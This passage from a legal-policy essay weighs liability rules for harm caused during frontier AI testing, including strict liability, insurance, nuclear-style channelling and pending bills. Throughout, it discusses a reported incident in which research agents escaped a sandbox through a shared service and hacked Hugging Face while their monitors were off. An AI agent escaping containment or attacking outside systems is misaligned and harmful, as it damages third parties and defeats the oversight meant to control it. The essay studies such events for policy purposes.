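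Hurd points out that most accidents aren't like this. A reservoir owner who floods his neighbour's mine gains nothing and loses his water. Birch likewise gained nothing from the attack on the hospitals. Birch did benefit from being free to run the test, but Ash did too, so the argument again fails to distinguish them.

The gain is also far smaller than the loss. If Birch made $300,000 from the test and gave it all up, the hospitals would recover 0.06% of their loss. A principle about returning unfair gains can't easily justify damages more than a thousand times the gain. It also implies that operators who make no profit owe nothing. The United States made no money from its bomb tests at Bikini, but this does not seem to weaken the islanders' claim.

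Keating offers a better version. He argues that most accidents today come from organised activities that do the same thing again and again, so the law should treat accidents as a cost of the activity instead of looking for one person who caused each of them. A company that runs 1,000 tests like Birch's has a

1 − 0.999^1000 = 0.632

or 63% chance of at least one accident. Each accident is bad luck, but for a company of that size, having one at some point is close to an ordinary business expense. It can set money aside and charge its customers slightly more, so that the people who benefit from the tests share the cost. Keating therefore thinks that strict liability can reduce the effects of moral luck, because neither the victim nor a single unlucky employee has to bear a crushing loss.

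The ability to spread losses is a reason to make a large laboratory pay for harm even when it was careful. It can spread the loss over many tests and customers, while a harmed hospital group that it has never dealt with usually can't do so as easily. The argument is much weaker for a small laboratory that runs one test, because making it pay does little more than move the loss from one unlucky organisation to another.

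*Moral and Legal Responsibility* (1990), a University of Pittsburgh dissertation, makes the related complaint that when people can't predict whether the law will hold them liable, the law fails to respect them as beings who make choices. This would be a serious problem if a court took Birch by surprise by inventing strict liability after the accident. But if the rule is already in force, Birch knows beforehand that it will have to pay for any harm, and it can decide not to run the test. The hospitals had no such choice.

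### How each rule affects the decision to test

The choice of rule also affects how many tests laboratories run and how carefully they run them. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Shavell compares the two rules by separating an operator's level of care from its level of activity. A driver's care includes how fast he drives and how often he looks in the mirror. His activity is how many miles he drives.

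Under negligence, a driver who takes reasonable care never has to pay for hitting a pedestrian. He therefore ignores the risk to pedestrians when he decides whether to make a trip, and may drive even when the trip is worth little to him. Under strict liability, he pays for every accident, so he drives only when the trip is worth more to him than the damages he can expect to pay.

Courts could in theory avoid this problem by treating unnecessary driving as careless. Shavell doubts that they are able to, because they would have to decide how many miles each person ought to drive. For a laboratory, they would have to decide whether a test was worth running at all. (California's public nuisance claim may require a judge to consider something like this.)

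Suppose a test is worth $1.3 million to a laboratory. Proper care costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million harm from 1% to 0.1%. This reduces the expected harm from $5 million to $0.5 million. Spending $1 million to prevent $4.5 million of expected harm is reasonable, so a laboratory that doesn't do it is negligent.

The table shows what each choice is worth on average, in millions of dollars. The last column adds together the laboratory and its possible victims:

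| Choice | Laboratory under negligence | Laboratory under strict liability | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test without care | −3.7 | −3.7 | −3.7 |
| Test with care | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Both rules make care worthwhile for a laboratory that runs the test. But under negligence, the careful laboratory gains $0.3 million and goes ahead, although the test does more harm than good on average. Strict liability gives the better result here, because the laboratory expects to lose $0.2 million and doesn't run the test.

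Suppose the test also gives the public $0.4 million of benefits that the laboratory can't charge for, such as warnings about weak software. The careful test then has a total net benefit of $0.2 million, so somebody should run it. But the laboratory still expects to lose $0.2 million under strict liability, so it won't run the test. The acid store that saved the town's waterworks money raised the same problem.

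With these figures, strict liability leads to the right decision if the public benefit is less than $0.2 million, and negligence leads to the right decision if the benefit is more. Negligence in effect subsidises the test by $0.5 million at the possible victims' expense. If the public benefit is real, the government could instead keep strict liability and pay the laboratory $0.4 million. The laboratory would then gain $0.2 million and run the test, and any victims would have a right to compensation. That would be fairer, provided officials can tell which tests deserve the money.

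Strict liability also gives laboratories a better reason to improve safety beyond what courts require. Shavell notes that if courts leave safety research out of the standard of care, companies will do too little of it under negligence. In this example, research that halved the remaining chance of harm would turn the laboratory's expected loss of $0.2 million into a gain of $0.05 million, before the cost of the research. Under negligence, the laboratory would gain nothing from this research, because it already avoids liability by taking ordinary care.

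All these results assume that the laboratory knows the odds. Under strict liability, it will run the test if it thinks the chance of harm is below

0.3 / 500 = 0.06%

or about 1 in 1,700. If its staff wrongly believe that the chance is 1 in 10,000, they will expect to pay only $50,000 in damages and go ahead. Strict liability can't stop an operator that is sincerely overconfident. It does make that operator pay for its mistake, which gives it a reason to check its estimate first.

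Victims can also affect the risk, for instance by choosing how much to keep on computers connected to the internet. Shavell proves that when operators and victims are strangers, no rule based on their care and the harm done will lead both to choose the right level of activity. For that, each side would have to bear the whole loss, but victims don't bear it if the operator compensates them. He concludes that strict liability is better when limiting what operators do matters more than limiting what victims do. This is true of blasting and keeping tigers, where the victims are usually going about ordinary life. It also seems true when the victims are hospitals that use the internet.

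Shavell suggests that his analysis may help explain why people who create nonreciprocal risks should be strictly liable, though he suspects Fletcher would not welcome this support. Fletcher sees little point in strict liability for ordinary driving, because drivers endanger one another equally, but Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that courts are wrong to reserve strict liability for unusual dangers. If frontier tests became routine, Fletcher's argument for strict liability would weaken only where the people at risk were also running such tests, while the economic argument would not weaken at all.

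### When an operator can't pay for the harm

Strict liability works in these examples partly because the laboratory can afford the damages. An operator is judgment-proof if it couldn't pay the full amount a court might award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that such an operator treats a liability larger than its assets as if it were equal to its assets. An electricity company with $100 million in assets can't lose more than that, so it may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

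Change the test so that the possible harm is $50 billion and care cuts its chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. With care, the expected harm is still $0.5 million, so without public benefits the test still isn't worth running. But the laboratory has only $5 billion in assets. If the worst happens, it goes bankrupt and leaves at least $45 billion of the damage unpaid. Its expected payment is therefore

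$5 billion / 100,000 = $50,000

and the careful test is worth 1.3 − 1 − 0.05 = $0.25 million to it. It runs the test even under strict liability.

The laboratory would do even better by not taking care. Its expected payment would rise to $0.5 million, but it would save the $1 million that care costs and gain $0.8 million overall. Care would prevent $4.5 million of expected harm, but the laboratory would bear only $0.45 million of that harm. A negligence rule wouldn't solve this problem either, because the laboratory would still gain more without care ($0.8 million) than with it ($0.3 million).

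Shavell finds that negligence does preserve the motive for care somewhat better than strict liability. Under negligence, taking care removes the threat of liability completely, while under strict liability it only makes liability less likely. In this example, care becomes worthwhile for the laboratory under negligence once its assets exceed

$1 million / 0.0001 = $10 billion

Under strict liability, care reduces the laboratory's chance of paying by 0.00009, so care is worthwhile only if the laboratory has assets of at least about $11.1 billion. A laboratory with $10.5 billion would therefore take care under the other rule but not under strict liability.

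Shavell's model treats care as effort rather than money. In *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, MacMinn (2002) finds that a judgment-proof operator may take more care under strict liability if care costs money. If the laboratory later goes bankrupt, the money it spent on care costs it nothing, since it would have lost that money anyway. But the chance of bankruptcy is only 1 in 100,000, so the distinction between effort and money barely matters here.

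A laboratory in this position also has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. At a fair price, full cover would cost $0.5 million, and nine-tenths of that would go towards damage that the laboratory could otherwise avoid paying for by going bankrupt. Governments can make insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may keep out some operators who have few assets but whose activities are worthwhile.

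Hurd's tax on risk looks more attractive here than it did for Ash and Birch. The laboratory could never pay $50 billion after a disaster, but it could easily pay $0.5 million before the test, and that would be enough to make it cancel. If it planned to run the test without care, the tax would be $5 million. The risk is still hard to estimate, because the safety analysis may be flawed, as Ord and colleagues warned. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of disaster if it is, the correct tax would be about twice the amount calculated from the laboratory's own figures.

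## Proposed liability rules for testing frontier AI

Strict liability, compulsory insurance and a tax on risk can all make a laboratory count the harm a test might do to others as one of its own costs, but only if they apply to tests. Many government rules for AI apply only once a company releases a model, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

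### Rules that start when a model goes on sale

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a company puts an AI system or model on the market or into service. This exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, such as trying a diagnostic system on actual patients. Real-world testing means a trial the developer chooses to run in the outside world, so a sandbox test probably doesn't count as one if the agents escape.

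Companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must also reduce systemic risks, including risks from developing those models. This gives the authorities some control over how OpenAI tests a model it sells, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but much less over a research model used only inside the company. The Act provides for fines, not damages, so Hugging Face would not have been compensated under it.

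The EU's new Product Liability Directive looks more promising for victims. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, without proof of fault. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. However, only individuals can claim, so the hospital group whose computers Birch's agent damaged would get nothing under the Directive. A patient harmed because the hospital's records had vanished could claim, but a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it did not put the product on the market or into service, and Birch could argue that it had never put the model on the market.

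For released models, the Directive has a state-of-knowledge defence like the one for environmental damage. It covers defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, though member states can restrict it. How much it would help an AI developer depends on how a court describes the defect, because the particular weakness that made an agent misbehave may have been unknown even though it is well known that agents misbehave. In 1995 Germany's highest civil court ruled on a similar question, under the earlier version of the law, after a mineral water bottle exploded and injured a child. The bottler argued that no technique could have found the tiny crack, but the court refused the defence because bottlers knew that such bottles sometimes burst.

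The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability, but the EU never adopted it (Tran 2026, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*).

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. It is unclear whether it would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others.

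A lawyer could argue that the break-in happened outside OpenAI's test because Hugging Face's servers weren't part of it. The exclusion is sensible because testers provoke bad behaviour deliberately, and the department would learn little if laboratories had to report every instance within 15 days. But this reason applies only to behaviour that stays inside the test. The bill could keep the exclusion but end it when a test reaches somebody else's computers.

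The law also covers a company offering the system to others only if the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If this threshold applies to a particular model rather than a whole product line, the law would not cover a new model in its first months, when people know least about it.

A few laws do cover what happens inside a laboratory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and send the state regular summaries. They must also report a loss of control if it kills or injures somebody, which the Hugging Face attack did not. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* describes a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. In the text published by the New York State Senate, catastrophic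 risk includes risk from a developer's own "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, but the potential harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

These laws require developers to share information but don't provide compensation for harm. People harmed by a test still depend mainly on ordinary negligence and nuisance law, which has never required the defendant to have sold anything. California's section 1714.46 bars developers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, whether or not they have released it.

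### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that ordinary negligence law isn't enough. He would put frontier AI development in the same legal category as blasting, crop dusting and keeping wild animals.

One of his reasons is that fault is hard to prove. Hugging Face would have to establish what counts as reasonable care in training, testing and containing a model, and then prove that OpenAI fell short of it. Even developers cannot yet verify whether a model will behave as they intend, and they hold most of the evidence. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would only have to show that OpenAI's agents caused the damage and that it resulted from the danger that makes such agents hazardous.

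The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, uses the same reasoning in a model bill. In its summary for lawmakers, the institute writes, "Victims can't prove what they can't see."

Weil's other reason is residual risk, the risk that remains even when a developer is careful. He wrote in the week that OpenAI disclosed its role, when the company's precautions looked respectable. OpenAI had rules that forbade this conduct, training meant to make the models follow them, and an isolated test environment with very limited network access. Weil thought these measures were "not obviously careless" and took their failure as a sign that the residual risk is substantial.

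About a month later, OpenAI's technical report showed that its staff had seen agents take over the shared service before the attack, and that its monitors were off. The attack now looks more like an accident that ordinary care would have prevented. If most accidents in tests are of this kind, the threat of liability for negligence should be enough to prevent them, as Judge Posner reasoned in the chemical spill case. The agents' first escape in May, through flaws that nobody knew about, better supports Weil's argument.

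However, the same report strengthens his point about proof. Outsiders know what OpenAI's staff saw on 5 July mainly because OpenAI published it. If the company had disclosed less, outsiders might still think the attack was bad luck.

A court applying the Restatement's test for abnormally dangerous activities would consider how much danger remains after proper care, which nobody has measured for frontier AI tests. A legislature can act without that measurement. Congress imposed strict liability on oil drilling by statute, and it could do the same for frontier AI tests.

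The Future of Life Institute also objects that developers use contracts to shift liability to business customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a provider whose terms make the customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A laboratory that tests its own model has no such customer, so it should be easier to decide who pays for harm caused by a test than for an accident after release.

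### Charging for a disaster that nobody could pay for

Even under strict liability, a developer may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes (the judgment-proof problem). Weil would require developers to carry insurance, but he accepts that some risks are uninsurable because they are too large or could cause losses for many policyholders at once. For these risks, he suggests that courts award punitive damages in cases involving smaller harms, in proportion to the uninsurable risk the developer's conduct created.

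A simple way to apply this principle is

punitive damages = (chance of disaster × harm nobody could pay for) / chance of a smaller accident

Suppose a test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $20 million break-in and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster. The laboratory's assets and insurance come to $5 billion, so $95 billion of the disaster would go unpaid. If the break-in occurs, the punitive damages should be

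(0.000001 × $95 billion) / 0.001 = $95 million

on top of the $20 million in compensation. The laboratory's expected payments are then

(0.001 × $115 million) + (0.000001 × $5 billion) = $120,000

for each test. This equals the expected harm, which is $20,000 from break-ins and $100,000 from disasters. The laboratory would therefore face the full cost of its tests, although it could never pay for the disaster itself.

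The amount of punitive damages must change if the laboratory changes its precautions. Suppose it halves the chance of small break-ins but does nothing about disasters. If the punitive damages stayed at $95 million, the expected amount per test would fall from $95,000 to $47,500, even though a disaster was as likely as before. To prevent this, the court would have to double the award to $190 million. The laboratory would, in effect, pay more for each break-in because it had made break-ins rarer, which could be hard to explain to a jury.

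The award also depends on the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If one expert estimates that chance at 1 in 1,000,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the first would recommend an award of $95 million and the second $950 million. Ord and colleagues showed that the possibility of an error in the analysis can matter more than the probability it estimates.

American law would also limit punitive damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. In this example, an award of $95 million is less than five times the compensation, but $950 million is more than 47 times. In 2007 the Court added that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, so a careful laboratory would not have to pay them.

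Legislatures could change the last of these rules, but "punitive" would then be a misleading name, because the payment would not imply that the laboratory deserved punishment. The payment would be closer to Hurd's tax on risk, except that the laboratory would pay it after a small accident instead of before the test. It would also bring back the problem of luck, since Birch would pay $115 million and Ash nothing for an identical test.

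### Insurance before the test

Weil wants the insurance requirement to begin when a developer starts using a model internally, and perhaps earlier. A policy that a laboratory buys at release would not cover the tests it ran before then.

Compulsory insurance can make a laboratory pay for the risk of a test before anyone gets hurt. Suppose an insurer charges $600,000 to cover a test without monitors and $100,000 to cover it with them. A laboratory that could install the monitors for $200,000 would save $300,000 overall, even if its managers were sure that nothing would go wrong.

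But insurance can make people less careful, because somebody else will pay for the accident. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers do enough to overcome it. Insurers can make the policyholder bear part of each loss, monitor its conduct, require precautions or refuse coverage. They sometimes pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules. In other cases they have underpriced risks to win customers, accepted superficial compliance, or encouraged policyholders to hide information.

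Trout concludes that insurance can help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers. If a product injures its buyers, sales may fall, which gives the company a reason to improve it. Test accidents mostly harm people who aren't customers. If an escaped agent attacks a hospital that has never bought anything from the laboratory, the hospital can't punish the laboratory by taking its business elsewhere.

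Trout doesn't expect an ordinary insurance market to be enough. He proposes that governments require developers to insure against catastrophic risks only, and encourage the industry to form one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual that the developers own together. A developer could not meet the requirement through a captive, an insurance company of its own. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though he says it did not fund this research. His proposal would create demand for AI insurance, but barring captives and favouring a single mutual would not obviously help his employer.

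### The nuclear power model

Nuclear liability law combines compulsory insurance with a rule about who is liable. Under international conventions from the 1960s, the operator of a nuclear plant must pay for an accident whether or not it was at fault, and victims generally can't claim from anyone else. Lawyers call this channelling. If a reactor leaks because of a faulty valve, the victims claim from the operator, not the company that made the valve. The operator must have insurance or other financial security, and many countries cap what it owes.

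The United States reaches a similar result by a different route. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, victims may sue other companies, but the operator's cover pays for them all. A large plant must carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With roughly 95 reactors, that makes about

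$500 million + (95 × $166 million) ≈ $16.3 billion

Beyond this amount, victims would depend on Congress.

Each nuclear plant owner may have to pay for another owner's accident, so each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up its own body to inspect the plants.

In a 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout proposed similar rules for what he calls critical AI occurrences, events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The developer alone would be liable, regardless of fault, up to a limit, and would have to insure against that liability.

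Channelling liability to the developer suits tests better than it suits released models. After release, several companies may have adapted a model or connected it to other software, and it can seem unfair to hold the original developer responsible for what all of them do. In a test, the laboratory has usually trained the model, built the sandbox and chosen the task, and it can stop the test at any time. If the laboratory alone were liable, Hugging Face would not have to find out whether OpenAI's software supplier was partly to blame. The supplier would have less reason to fix flaws in its software, but OpenAI could still insist on better software or buy it elsewhere.

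The cap is harder to justify. When the Fukushima accident released radiation over a large area of Japan in 2011, the operator's compulsory cover for the site was 120 billion yen. Compensation has since passed 10 trillion yen. Japanese law did not cap the operator's liability, so the company owed the rest, but it could pay only because the government provided enormous financial support. If liability had been capped at the insured amount, victims would have received little more than 1% of their losses unless the state stepped in.

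A cap also conflicts with Weil's punitive damages, which are meant to make a developer take account of harm it could never pay for. A cap lets the developer ignore any harm above the limit. Trout answers that insurers can cover a limited risk and then insist on precautions, which may do more good than unlimited liability that no developer could pay. That is plausible if the insurer understands the danger. Nuclear insurers have few accidents to learn from, but they can draw on decades of reactor engineering. Insurers of AI tests have less evidence, and one flaw in widely used software could let agents escape from several laboratories in the same week, leaving the shared fund to cover all the claims at once.

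Someone also has to cover losses above the limit. Tran notes that states sometimes pay for nuclear accidents as a last resort, but asks what would justify using public money to underwrite private AI companies if their work doesn't clearly produce a public good. The justification seems stronger for a test that protects the public than for one that mainly helps a company finish its next product.

### Liability and the motive to keep quiet

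Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule but make it easier for victims to use. When a model behaves in a way that closely resembles serious human wrongdoing, he thinks developers should have a duty of care that also covers economic injury. This could help Hugging Face recover the cost of its investigators. He would also let a case go to a jury without further proof of carelessness if the model did something like an intentional tort or a crime.

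In practice, these changes would bring his proposal closer to Weil's than their labels suggest. Both proposals would relieve Hugging Face of much of the burden of proving what went wrong inside OpenAI. But if a laboratory convinced the jury that it took reasonable care, it would be liable only under Weil's rule.

His objection that liability discourages laboratories from investigating and disclosing risks applies differently to the two rules. Under negligence, a laboratory that finds a flaw in its sandbox must fix it or risk having the discovery used as evidence against it. Under strict liability, the laboratory must pay for the harm whether or not it knew about the flaw, so it has less reason to avoid looking for flaws, and finding one may save it money.

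Telling others is a different matter. As Weil points out, Hugging Face learned whose model had attacked it only when OpenAI came forward. Suppose a laboratory faces the $115 million bill from the earlier example, and there is a 30% chance that the victim will trace the attack if the laboratory keeps quiet. Its expected cost is then

0.3 × $115 million = $34.5 million

so silence saves it about $80 million on average. A penalty for concealment would have to exceed about $268 million to make confession the cheaper choice. Under negligence, a laboratory that could prove it had been careful would have less reason to hide.

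Scaled punitive damages would make this worse. A laboratory that studied the chance of a catastrophe might produce the estimate that a victim's lawyer needed to multiply the award. Courts could use an industry-wide estimate instead, but then a laboratory with better containment would face the same multiplier as the others.

Under the Oil Pollution Act, an operator that fails to report a spill loses its liability cap. A law on AI tests could likewise cap damages only for laboratories that report an escape promptly. But such a rule works only for escapes the laboratory notices, and OpenAI didn't notice the July attack until a week after it had ended.

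Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is not enough. He calls for regulation in advance, with a government body or neutral outside experts ensuring that developers properly investigate and reduce their risks. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Marius Hobbhahn, founder of the research group Apollo Research, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should require embedded evaluations while companies develop models and use them internally. An embedded evaluator with access during the July test could have asked why the monitors were off.

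Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would require independent evaluation of the most powerful models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the government could also, with a judge's approval, block the release or use of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. That threshold is suited to catastrophes and would probably not have let anyone stop OpenAI from resuming its test on 7 July.

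Regulation in advance fails if the regulator just accepts the operator's forecast, as happened at Macondo. It also cannot compensate people harmed by an accident in an activity the regulator approved. So a government that adopts Ramakrishnan's proposal must still decide who pays for that harm.

### Whether liability would prevent useful tests

Another objection to strict liability is that it could make the public less safe, because a laboratory that fears a lawsuit may skip a test that would have shown which safeguards a model needs.

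Suppose a test carries $0.5 million of expected harm but finds faults that would cause $4 million of expected harm after release. If the laboratory is strictly liable for both, skipping the test saves it $0.5 million and costs it $4 million, so it runs the test. If it is liable only for accidents during testing, it saves $0.5 million by skipping the test and releases a more dangerous model. The objection that strict liability discourages testing therefore applies to a rule that treats tests more harshly than releases, but not to one that treats them alike.

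The EU's Product Liability Directive has the opposite bias, because it covers harm from released products but not harm from tests. It gives a laboratory selling to European consumers a reason to test its models, but no reason to protect outsiders during those tests.

Treating both alike doesn't help with research models that a laboratory will never release, or with tests whose results mostly help other people defend their computers. In these cases, the government could keep strict liability and subsidise the test or its insurance.

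A legislature could also limit damages for tests that meet an official containment standard. This would reassure laboratories but would have the same weakness as the EU's permit defence, because the standard might be too lax. A standard written before May 2026 might well have accepted the shared service through which OpenAI's agents escaped.

### What the bills would change

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, his statement supports strict liability. Existing law generally holds creators liable only if they were careless or intended harm, and legal experts doubt that it covers AI agents well. Weil warned that an agent could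 do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

The administration's approach does have one advantage over the new rules that begin at release, since existing negligence and nuisance law already covers tests.

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would change the federal hacking law. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply to people who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers who knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

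This would remove much of the difficulty over intent. OpenAI knew that its agents could hack, because it was measuring how well they did it. A case over the July attack would depend on whether a sandbox without monitors was a reasonable safeguard. MeriTalk's account mentions no exemption for tests.

The bill's criminal penalties are much more severe than its rules on compensation. Before announcing the bill, Hawley described it as covering agents that companies design "in a reckless fashion", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. But the terms "reason to know" and "reasonable safeguards" sound more like negligence than recklessness. Murphy has said the bill would threaten company heads with prison, which the law seldom imposes for negligence. Yet a careful laboratory would not have to compensate its victims under the bill.

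Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged the Senate subcommittee to go further and adopt strict liability for developers. Roll Call reports that Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee mostly stressed competition with China.

Two state bills, the New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), would impose strict liability. However careful a developer had been, it would be liable if its AI did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human did it. Courts would presume that the AI had the relevant state of mind if a person who acted the same way would have had it. Under either bill, Hugging Face would not need to prove that anybody at OpenAI knew of the break-in.

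New York's bill applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train, and covers only injuries to people who were not using the model. Rhode Island's bill applies to developers of any size and also covers injuries to users. Under either bill, a developer can defend itself by showing that the AI met the standard of care for humans doing the same work, or that it merely performed badly in a way that wouldn't be wrongful in a person.

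In New York, these defenses would defeat only the strict liability claim. In Rhode Island, they would also defeat claims under other laws, including ordinary negligence. A careless laboratory could therefore sometimes be better off with Rhode Island's bill than without it.

Gilrein (2026), writing for the technology industry group TechNet, objected to the Rhode Island bill on the ground that no clear human standard of care exists for models that can do almost anything. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) objected that a model's original developer has little knowledge of, or control over, how others use it. Both objections have some force for released models, but they are weak for a hacking test. Human security testers have a clear standard, which is to stay out of systems they have no permission to enter, and a laboratory can see and control its own test.

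The bills have a different problem with tests. New York's bill applies only if the user of the model did not intend the harmful conduct and could not reasonably have anticipated it. In a test, the laboratory is both developer and user. Birch built a sandbox because it anticipated that an agent might escape, so Birch could argue that the bill does not make it strictly liable. The hospitals would then have to prove negligence, and Birch was not negligent. The bill might therefore fail to help victims when no one was negligent, which is when strict liability matters most.

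Rhode Island's version applies only if the user was not negligent, so Birch would have to pay. A careless laboratory could try to avoid paying by arguing that it was negligent as a user, but it would then be liable for negligence anyway. Either legislature could solve the problem by adding that a developer does not count as a user of its own model.

The table compares the main approaches as they stood at the start of December 2026:

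| Approach | Who pays | Is care a defence? | Are tests covered? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House preference for lawsuits | Whoever a court finds liable | Usually | Yes, under general law | Current policy |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | The developer or whoever runs the agent | Yes | Probably | Announced, not law |
| New York A8833 | The developer of a very large model | No, but the AI's own good conduct is | Unclear when the developer is the user | No recorded progress beyond committee |
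| Rhode Island H 8052 | Any developer | No, but the AI's own good conduct is | Probably | Held for further study |

The state bills have made little progress. New York's bill went to committee the day it was introduced in June 2025, and LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A08833* (2025) lists no later action. In Rhode Island, a committee recommended in March 2026 that the House bill be held for further study, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026). A Senate version died on 20 June 2025, according to BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025).

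Other bills focus on product liability. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* describes the AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in 2025. It would let people sue developers over defective designs, missing warnings and broken promises, in some cases under strict liability. A New Jersey bill would make chatbot providers pay for injuries to users even if they took all reasonable care, but the National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* reports that neither house has passed it. A law like New Jersey's would not have helped Hugging Face, which was not using a chatbot when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

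Representative Lori Trahan's draft comes closer to Weil's position. Stanciuc reports that the draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Trahan is also reworking the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on overseeing the most capable models. As introduced, the bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her new version would override only less strict state laws, and that her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes.

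Federal bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump, who has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, could still veto what they pass.
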